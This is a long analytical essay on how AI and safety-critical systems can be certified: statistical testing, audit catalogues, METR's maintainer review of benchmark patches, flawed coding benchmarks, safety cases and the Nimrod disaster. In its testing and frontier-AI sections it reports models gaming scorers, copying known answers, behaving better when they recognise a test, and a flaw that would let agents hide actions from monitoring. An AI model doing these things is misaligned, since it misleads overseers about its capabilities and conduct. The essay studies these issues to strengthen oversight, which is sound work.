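The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample from the conditions of use, and the results cannot show whether they are. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 29,956 images in less than 17 minutes. If they all show one runway on one sunny morning, the aid could read every image correctly and still fail at another airport. Consecutive images are also nearly identical, so thousands of them may provide little more evidence than one independent test.

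Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can sometimes achieve a representative sample, and cite industrial cases where later operation confirmed the predictions. But they stress that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and when they wrote, nobody could convert a failure rate from one environment into a rate for another.

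A rule that says "test 29,956 approaches" is therefore incomplete until it also fixes how to choose them.

### The audit catalogue from TÜV Austria and Linz

The most careful attempt to fix this comes from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, introduced an audit catalogue for low-risk systems that learn from examples labelled with the right answer. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, then set out the principle behind it. They complained that the draft of the EU's AI Act demanded a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. In their view, an authority needs three things:

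1. a definition of the application domain, precise enough that people can draw random samples from it
2. minimum performance requirements, which follow from an analysis of the risks
3. a statistical test of those requirements on fresh, independent samples from the domain

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which the definition of the domain must cover the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs (such as camera settings) and the sampling procedure. The paper's example is a program that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the program is right on 85% of the blue parts and 5% of the red ones, it scores 69% when auditors pick parts at random from production and 45% when they pick equal numbers of each colour. Both scores are correct. The first estimates how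 often the program will be right in the factory, while the second weights both colours equally. A buyer can't interpret either score without knowing the sampling procedure.

Once the auditors have fixed the domain and the required performance, the rest is calculation. Suppose a program must be right more than 90% of the time, and the auditors allow a 5% risk of passing one that is not. If it gets 94 of 100 cases right, it fails the test, because a program with 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. If it gets 188 of 200 right, the observed accuracy is the same, but that probability falls to 3.2%, so it passes.

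The rules must also account for repeated attempts. If a manufacturer submits 14 versions that each just miss the requirement, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss a standard correction for multiple tests, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. A rulebook can easily require this correction, as long as the authority knows about every attempt.

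This proposal differs greatly from an ordinary test suite. Nessler and colleagues would keep a fixed procedure for drawing tests and draw new ones after training has finished. They call it a fallacy that a fixed set of tests could serve for certification, because once so much money depends on a set, information about it will get into training and the score will no longer predict performance on new cases. Each updated version would in principle also need a new test, although they would allow a small number of controlled updates between assessments.

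The domain is harder to formalise than the test. Nessler and colleagues concede that nobody can write a mathematical distribution covering all the inputs of a realistic application. The domain has to be described in words, clearly enough for informed outsiders to understand it consistently. Schweighofer and colleagues admit that readings will still differ slightly, and appeal to an "average informed user", much as courts ask what an average consumer would expect. On this approach, the true domain is what such users collectively understand the description to mean.

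The applicant presumably drafts the description of the domain, and the auditors examine it. This isn't stated outright, but the applicant must define, in a similar way, the abnormal situations that the system has to detect. An applicant who drafts the domain has a reason to leave out difficult conditions. A narrow domain is legitimate if it appears on the certificate and users respect it, but the audits also found gaps that are harder to justify. Some applicants had collected data only in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for systems they meant to sell across Europe. Others had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them.

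An authority could replace the average informed user with a vote. For example, twenty pilots could decide by majority whether a photograph of a hazy runway shows clear daylight. Counting the votes would be mechanical, but each pilot would still be interpreting the phrase "clear daylight". It would be better to define it as visibility above a stated distance, which an instrument can measure. Such definitions can remove a good deal of interpretation from the domain, though somebody must first notice that haze matters.

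The authority also has to decide who sets the permitted risk of a wrong pass. Schweighofer and colleagues tie this limit to the residual risk the developers are willing to bear. That seems reasonable for scratched paint, since the developers and their customers pay for mistakes, but passengers might not accept the same arrangement for a landing aid.

Chatbots are harder still to test because users choose the inputs. Nessler and colleagues think auditors can test answers to typical opening prompts, but not what a determined user could extract. Suppose one typical prompt in a million unlocks dangerous instructions. A random sample of 30,000 prompts has only about a 3% chance of including one, while someone who has read about such a prompt needs only one attempt. Random sampling measures how often ordinary users will encounter the fault, so an authority that worries about attackers has to search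 for such prompts deliberately.

The scheme is still private. Schweighofer and colleagues state that it is neither accredited nor a substitute for the assessment the AI Act requires. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* adds that the full catalogue was not public, so outside auditors could not use it directly. Winter and colleagues had already written that the "experienced judgments" of auditors play a crucial role in most certification. The later work still relies on this judgement, but limits much of it to decisions about the domain and the thresholds, which others can inspect before anyone knows the result.

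### When maintainers review what the tests accept

An authority also needs to know whether passing the tests means that the system did what people wanted. Software is a good place to check, because an automatic grader and an expert can assess the same work. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, published such a comparison in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a real problem and writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the grader runs tests on the result.

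METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 patches by humans that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told which patches came from a model, although they might have guessed from the style or remembered an old patch. For each patch, they said whether they would merge it or request changes.

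The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 percentage points below the grader's before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the grader, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

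The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable patches from models as often as acceptable patches from humans. It is also based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its calculations. But even at 54%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, so inconsistent reviewing is unlikely to explain all of it.

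METR also tried a more lenient standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The scores were again about half the grader's. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem at all, even though they passed every test.

The comparison has limits, most of which METR points out. It covers one benchmark, one way of running the models and none of the models released since. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and METR asked them to overlook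 missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen with newer models, but not in every analysis, and METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

A project that merged every patch the grader passed would have accepted a lot of work its own maintainers didn't want. But the grader always returns the same verdict on the same patch, while the maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted. The figures don't show whether the original reviewers or the later ones were mistaken. About 85% of the human patches reached the 80% mark, so the disagreement seems to be largely about final details.

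An earlier, smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* of 2025, had a similar result. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches and found none that the projects could merge unchanged. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average. Both projects have unusually strict standards for documentation and style, so agents might do better elsewhere.

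### Deciding what counts as a pass

Even an automatic score depends on decisions about what to count. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In June 2026, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differ in how they treat runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The estimate is lower if these runs count as failures than if they count as successes, and this choice changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR considered none of the figures robust.

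A rulebook could count cheating as failure, but someone would still have to recognise it. In the 2025 comparison, some agents found the original human patch on the internet. METR excluded those runs, then checked the other runs on the same tasks by hand and found more. Once testers know a trick, they can block it or write a program that detects it. But a new trick may look like an ingenious solution, and testers need some idea of what the task was for to decide whether it was legitimate.

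OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in 2026 and found faults in the tests of both. In February, it reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, and some models had seen the problems during training. The flawed tests are surprising because human reviewers had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests, which is why it is called "Verified". They also matter for METR's comparison, which assumed that maintainers would reject whatever the grader rejected. METR had checked this assumption on patches for 27 tasks and found only one where the grader was wrong. However, METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and OpenAI had looked only at tasks where models did badly, so both figures could be accurate.

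OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, its own *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent-based review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

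The faults can lower or raise a model's score. Some correct solutions fail because the tests require details that the instructions never mention, or because the instructions are misleading. Some incomplete solutions pass because the tests check too little of the requested feature. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. These passes might come from weak tests, good guesses or solutions the model had seen before. The score alone doesn't show which, so nobody can correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

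The reviewers also disagreed with the agents about what was wrong. The problem the reviewers reported most often was low test coverage, which they found in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found it in 4.1%. This matters beyond software rankings because OpenAI uses such evaluations in its decisions about deployment and safety.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which was not true of some Volkswagen diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the cars would have passed those too.

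Language models can do something similar without anyone programming them to, if they recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in a fraction p of all other situations, including ordinary use. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − r) × p instead of p. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, the authority would need about 3 / ((1 − r) × p) tests. If the model recognises 90% of its tests, the number needed rises from 29,956 to about 300,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough.

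Models recognise tests fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

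Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive its users or secretly break rules. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also altered the model's written reasoning to make it more or less aware of being tested, and the model misbehaved less when it was more aware. Part of the improvement may therefore be absent in ordinary use, though this result doesn't show how much.

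Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outside evaluators can conclude. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure is at best a rough guide to r, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

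A model can behave differently in tests without scheming, because it may have learned that contrived dilemmas call for especially careful answers. Either way, the authority can no longer use the failure rate in the tests to estimate the failure rate in use.

### Which faults better suites would remove

Defenders of testing can rightly reply that many of these faults belong to particular suites. Engineers can rewrite misleading instructions, relax tests that demand unstated details and add tests for parts of a feature that a suite leaves unchecked. OpenAI recommends that experienced developers write benchmark tasks for the purpose instead of collecting them from old projects, and notes that AI models have made mistakes in benchmarks easier to find. Drawing new tests after training, as Nessler and colleagues propose, would deal with leaked answers. Automatic style checks would catch some of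 the patches that METR's maintainers rejected.

Improving the suite can also reduce evaluation awareness. Testers can use recorded requests from real users, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The European Union's emissions rules now include tests on ordinary roads for much the same reason. Recorded requests work well for common situations, but they will include few examples of rare ones, such as an agent having the chance to secretly copy itself to another computer, and a model can recognise invented examples more easily. Limited, closely supervised trials in real use would supply genuine examples, but the certifier would have to accept some of the risk before knowing how large it is.

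Running three billion hours of tests to show that failures are extremely rare is impractical, even if every hour is perfectly representative. Testers can concentrate on difficult conditions and correct for this in the calculation. This may save a great deal of work if they know which conditions are difficult and how often they occur, but they don't know either of these things for an unfamiliar kind of failure.

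A representative sample can also become unrepresentative over time. An airport may install new runway lights, or pilots may start to rely on the aid in ways the manufacturer never intended. A rule can require monitoring, and a new assessment when measured conditions leave a stated range. That covers brightness and visibility, which the aid's camera can record, but not changes in pilots' habits unless somebody thought to measure them.

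Adding more cases to a test suite also does not change what the suite scores. A suite that checks only the reported position of the runway could grow from 30,000 approaches to 30 million without revealing that the display draws the pilot's eyes away from another aircraft.

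## Safety cases and the weighing of evidence

An authority deciding whether to certify the landing aid will usually have more than test results. The manufacturer might also supply a proof that the software never shows guidance without a runway, a study of where pilots look during an approach, and a plan for keeping the camera clean. These items have no common scale, so nobody can add them into a score. A safety case connects them in an argument, which lets an assessor see what each item contributes. DO-178C does not state that argument, so Holloway had to reconstruct it.

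### Claims, argument steps and evidence

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe such an argument as a hierarchy. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that directly justify some of these claims. Each step derives a broader claim from narrower ones, or from evidence, up to the claim at the top. They call the whole structure an assurance case, a wider term than "safety case" that also covers properties such as security.

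Suppose a hospital wants to use a triage model, which reads arriving patients' symptoms and vital signs and puts each patient in the emergency or routine queue. The top claim of the safety case is that the model is acceptably safe for adult patients at this hospital for one year, where "acceptably safe" means that every serious hazard stays within a limit the hospital has set. Five claims support the top claim.

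| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the assessor has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: missed emergencies, false alarms and outages are the only serious hazards | A workshop with nurses, doctors and engineers, and past incident reports | The participants overlooked nothing serious |
| Missed emergencies: fewer than 1 in 200 emergency patients go to the routine queue | 8 misses among 4,000 past emergencies | Future patients will resemble those in the records, and the records correctly show who was an emergency |
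| False alarms: fewer than 1 in 10 routine patients go to the emergency queue | 540 false alarms among 6,000 past routine patients | The same |
| Outages: if the model stops, staff switch to manual triage within five minutes | 20 drills, the slowest taking four minutes | A busy night would go like the drills |
| Stability: if the other four claims are true at launch, they stay true all year | The hospital keeps one fixed version and checks a sample of cases every month | The checks would reveal a change before it did serious harm |

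The step from these claims to the top claim is deductive, so if all five are true, the top claim must be true. If the list of hazards is complete, every listed hazard is within its limit at launch, and nothing changes, then every serious hazard stays within its limit.

None of the five steps from evidence to claim is deductive. The model missed 0.2% of the past emergencies, and a standard calculation gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.36%, which is below 1 in 200 (0.5%). But the calculation assumes that the records are a random sample of the patients who will arrive next year. The hospital could make the logic neater by adding this assumption to the case as a separate claim, but the assessor would still have to decide whether to accept it, on much the same evidence as before.

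The engineers can also change the system so that the case depends less on the network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding learned components with simpler ones that guard against their mistakes. For example, a fixed rule could send everyone with a blood oxygen level below 90% to the emergency queue, whatever the network recommends. A formal proof could show that the program always obeys this rule, and doctors would only need to decide whether 90% is the right level. The approach works less well for self-driving cars, where a guard may itself need a trained network to see other vehicles.

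### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way of building such cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the steps between claims to be deductive wherever possible, and would allow weaker steps only if absolutely necessary. In the triage case, for example, the model would still look safe if the claim about hazards were left out, and a busy reader might not notice the gap. If the steps must be deductive, the hospital has to state that its list of hazards is complete, and a reviewer can then challenge that claim.

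Their method also requires a systematic search for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. If another hospital finds that the same model sent 3% of its emergencies to the routine queue, this rebuts the claim about missed emergencies by giving a reason to think it false. If a reviewer notices that the 4,000 records include no patients who needed an interpreter, this undercuts the claim, because the model may work well for these patients but the test provides no evidence that it does.

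The hospital can respond by testing the model on patients who needed an interpreter. Good results would answer the objection. It can also exclude these patients from the certificate, or record a residual doubt and ask the authority to accept it. In every case, the written argument keeps both the objection and the response.

The search ends when the case is indefeasible, which in practice means that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't require certainty. It doesn't matter whether the model misses 0.2% or 0.3% of emergencies, because both rates are within the limit of 1 in 200. But if patients who need an interpreter make up a fifth of arrivals, doubt about them has to be resolved, since a high miss rate among them could push the overall rate above the limit.

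An assessor still has to decide which doubts are credible and how much doubt is acceptable for the decision at hand. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) faced this problem in applying the method to an argument about cyberattacks aided by an advanced AI model. One claim was that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and a defeater challenged the evidence for it. For the sake of the exercise, the paper treated the remaining doubt as minor because it concerned how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it detects them. A firm might reasonably call the same doubt decisive if an attacker could copy its customer records in an hour.

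According to the paper, Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to propose thresholds that suit the system and the risks of deploying it. An authority could fix some of these thresholds in advance, for instance by ruling that any untested group larger than 1% of patients blocks approval. Assessors could apply this rule without further thought to patients who need an interpreter, but only once somebody had recognised them as a group worth counting.

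### What software can check

Rushby argued in *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010) that software could check the reasoning in a safety case, leaving human reviewers free to concentrate on the parts that need human judgement. If the hospital writes its argument in a logical language, a program can confirm that the five claims imply the top claim. It can also list every unsupported claim and unanswered defeater, and confirm that each link leads to a test report on the version of the model the hospital intends to use.

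*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses a program that reasons from logical rules to extend such checks to the content of cases. Such a program could reveal that one part of the triage case assumes a nurse confirms every decision while another assumes the model works unattended at night. Human reviewers could easily miss this contradiction in a case with hundreds of claims by several authors.

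However, a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby write that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, and contrast it with validation. They say that hazard analysis is "not an exact science" and that even its best methods require skill, knowledge and experience. They also say that assumptions about a system's surroundings are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering effort. In the triage case, the corresponding premises are the claims about hazards and stability, and the assumption that future patients will resemble past ones.

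A formal argument can also hide a shift in meaning. Suppose the doctors who labelled the records counted a patient as an emergency only if the patient later went to intensive care, while the hospital's limit applies to everyone who needs treatment within 15 minutes. The program accepts the step because both use the word "emergency". It could report the difference if the hospital wrote out both definitions, but somebody would have to suspect a difference before asking for them.

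In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon (2015) doubted that the benefits of formal logic in safety cases outweigh its drawbacks, partly because fewer people can read it. For example, a triage nurse may be the person most likely to notice that the records leave out patients with interpreters, but may be unable to follow a page of symbols. A hospital can reduce this problem by also keeping a plain-language version, but it must then make sure that both versions mean the same thing.

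### Putting a number on confidence

If each claim in a case is probable to some degree, it seems natural to calculate how probable the top claim is. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims. If they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The five claims are unlikely to be independent, because records that misrepresent future emergencies probably misrepresent routine patients too. But even without independence, we can limit the probability that all five are true. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of these chances, 25%. The probability that all five are true is therefore at least 75%. It is also at most 95%, because all five can't be more likely to be true together than each is alone.

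Because the final step is deductive, the top claim is at least as probable as all five claims being true. It could be more probable, because it can be true even if one of the five is false. For example, if the workshop overlooked a serious hazard that happened to stay within its limit all year, the claim about hazards would be false but the top claim would still be true.

This is a useful warning to an assessor who is comfortable with each claim separately. To guarantee 0.95 confidence in the top-level claim by this method, the assessor would need 0.99 confidence in each supporting claim. But the calculation becomes less informative as the number of claims grows. With 50 claims at 0.95, the product is about 0.08 and the guaranteed minimum is zero, yet few assessors would conclude that such a case is probably wrong.

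It is also unclear where the 0.95 for each claim should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby would weigh evidence partly by how well it distinguishes a claim from its negation. Eight misses in 4,000 emergencies are more than 100 times as likely if the true miss rate is 0.2% as if it is 0.5%, so they are strong evidence for the lower rate, provided the records are representative. If participants in a workshop name three hazards, that is much weaker evidence that there are only three, because they would probably have named the same three if there were a fourth that none of them had encountered.

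A regulator could improve on such guesses by recording how often past workshops missed a serious hazard that later appeared. If 30 out of 200 did, the regulator would have reason to start with 85% confidence that the next workshop's list includes every serious hazard. This figure would be more useful for a new version of a familiar product than for a new kind of AI system, whose hazards few people have encountered.

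Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). Some used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one claim depends on others. Others used Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows an assessor to leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence is thin. The inventors had seldom tested their techniques with experiments or historical data, and usually presented an example in which the result looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway varied these examples and found that the techniques could also produce implausible results.

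A simple average shows how that can happen. If the assessor is 95% sure of four claims in the triage case and only 5% sure of the claim about missed emergencies, the average is 0.77. Multiplication gave the same figure when every claim was at 0.95, but here the model almost certainly misses too many emergencies. That is a reason to refuse the certificate, and averaging it with good evidence about outages conceals it.

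Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system. Their conclusion leaves open whether a better technique could be validated. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats calculating confidence as a research topic, and expects that assessors will often just deal with the defeaters and then call their confidence "adequate". According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence.

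However, they describe a calculation in which a number based on judgement saves a great deal of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. If they were already 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, they can expect about 10n further hours without failure. A manufacturer that needs confidence in 100,000 hours of operation during the first year would then need 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies running at once. Experience from the first year would support the claim for the second, when more copies are in use.

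This is much more practical than three billion hours of testing. But the reduction in testing depends entirely on the initial 95%, which has to come from a convincing case that the engineers understood the system and built it correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that systems with learned components may not qualify, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

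The people who write a safety case normally want the authority to accept it. Nancy Leveson, who teaches safety engineering at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and to interpret ambiguous evidence in their favour. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so in her view safety specialists add something only if they try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

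Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who investigated the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot part of the aircraft's air ducts.

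The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed a safety case for the Nimrod in 2005. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make clear to its customer how many there were. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards on an inadequate basis.

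This is strong evidence that a safety case can satisfy everyone who has to sign it and still be worthless. It is weaker evidence that the format was to blame, since people who are already convinced that an aircraft is safe may fill in a checklist just as carelessly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the documents but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand.

The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 is a response to Leveson's criticism. Reviewers write counterclaims and even whole counter-cases, such as an argument that the triage model is unsafe, and the safety case's authors must respond. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters found in public safety cases to make this search more systematic. A reviewer could go through the categories one by one. The taxonomy still needs testing with users, and it covers only the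 kinds of doubt found in its sources.

Another common answer is to use independent reviewers, who have less reason to want approval. They also need time, access to the evidence and a willingness to say no, and calling them independent in a contract does not ensure any of these. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised the company for failing to do that job properly.

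The Nimrod case also shows that recording doubts has little effect if people can approve the safety case regardless. Software could enforce a rule against approval while any hazard remains open, which would have stopped BAE Systems from presenting the work as finished with 40% of the hazards open. The rule would also give people with a deadline a reason to mark hazards as closed. A program can check that every closed entry includes an explanation, but someone who knows the aircraft has to judge whether the explanation is adequate.

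### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have adapted safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and equated "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. Some early cases were inability arguments, in which developers claim that a model cannot carry out a harmful task, such as a serious cyberattack, because it failed at similar tasks in tests. These arguments are fairly simple, but developers cannot use them once a model succeeds at the tasks.

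In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how the frontier AI literature has understood safety cases. By their definition, a safety case always concerns deployment in a given context. That context is relatively easy to state for the triage model, which has one task in one hospital. But a general-purpose model may help one customer write letters while controlling another's servers, so a single case would have to cover very different hazards.

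*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most systematic method for constructing such cases. It offers reusable templates and classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that go into them. The claims include assertions about the system, limits on its behaviour and statements about its capabilities. The seven families of evidence include test results, operational data, formal methods and expert evidence.

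Expert opinion and mathematical proof can therefore support claims in the same safety case. In the triage case, a panel of doctors might judge that six of the eight missed emergencies were so unusual that an experienced nurse would have missed them too. No proof could establish this, but the panel's answer depends on who its members are. A template can require the hospital to name the members and record their reasons, but the assessor still has to decide how much weight to give their opinion, especially if the hospital chose them.

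Lee and colleagues also discuss systems with no reliable record of right answers, and illustrate their method with a government system that evaluates tenders. Developers often argue that such a system is no worse than what it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that many of these existing systems and human procedures were never formally certified. A triage model that matches the hospital's nurses may be acceptable, but if nobody has measured how often the nurses miss an emergency, the comparison can't show that the model's miss rate is below 1 in 200.

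The claim about stability would be hard to defend if the triage model relied on another company's language model. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update such models without notice, so the hospital can't freeze the version that the authority assessed. They propose linking claims to live measurements and updating the safety case as results arrive. Software could mark the claim about missed emergencies as unsupported as soon as the measured rate exceeded 1 in 200. The hospital would have to decide beforehand whether to switch the model off immediately or investigate first.

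OpenAI has applied the idea to an earlier decision, whether to continue training a model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its guidelines therefore list what such a case should contain, and the company expects to revise them.

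Some of the guidelines are close to rules that a machine could follow. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognise tests. They should also store records of the agents' actions in a form nobody can alter. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

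Other guidelines rely openly on judgement. They recommend that several senior managers review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also recommend dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the project has gone badly wrong and explain how it happened. This resembles Leveson's advice to try to show that a system is unsafe. None of these reports suggests a rule for deciding when a dissent is serious enough to stop a run.

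In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried that they rely on listing risks. The triage case's claim about hazards has the same weakness, although a hospital has decades of experience with what can go wrong in an emergency department. Mowshowitz also wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes, because the managers OpenAI named all come from a similar level of the company.

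By November, OpenAI had introduced a safety case process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. This is more scrutiny than a single manager's approval, but most of it happens inside the organisation that wants to train and sell the model.

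Internal challenge also depends on whether employees feel free to object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the handling of their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three were safety researchers, and one had co-led the company's safety-case programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute and can't show how common this fear is. If it is common, an assessor should give less weight to a safety case that records no dissent, because employees may have had doubts they didn't voice.

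Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses that such a case would need to address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, discovered several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. In a safety case, this would undercut any inference from clean monitoring results that the agents had behaved well. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

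## Verification of known requirements and the search for unknown failures

The safety case for the triage model includes a claim that the hospital has found every serious hazard. Nobody can confirm this by checking the hazards on the hospital's list, because a hazard that everyone overlooked is not on it. Somebody has to search for the missing hazards, which seems to be a different kind of work from verification.

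To verify the rule that every patient with a blood oxygen level below 90% goes to the emergency queue, an engineer checks whether the program ever puts such a patient in the routine queue. The work ends when a tool proves that this never happens or finds a counterexample.

A nurse might instead wonder whether the readings are right. Hospitals usually measure blood oxygen with a clip that shines light through a finger. Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that the clip missed low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. When it showed 92% to 96%, a blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% from White patients. The triage program could follow its rule perfectly and still send some patients with low oxygen to the routine queue.

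The nurse has changed the question from what the program does with a reading to what the reading means. The hospital now needs a different procedure, because studying the program would reveal nothing about the clip. It may also need a different standard of success, based on the oxygen in the blood instead of the number on the screen. Open-ended inquiry allows the question, the procedure and the standard to change, whereas verification keeps them fixed.

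| | Verification | Open-ended inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes as given | The requirement, the procedure and the standard for passing | A broad aim, such as keeping patients safe |
| What ends it | A proof, a counterexample or the last planned test | A decision that more searching isn't worth the cost |
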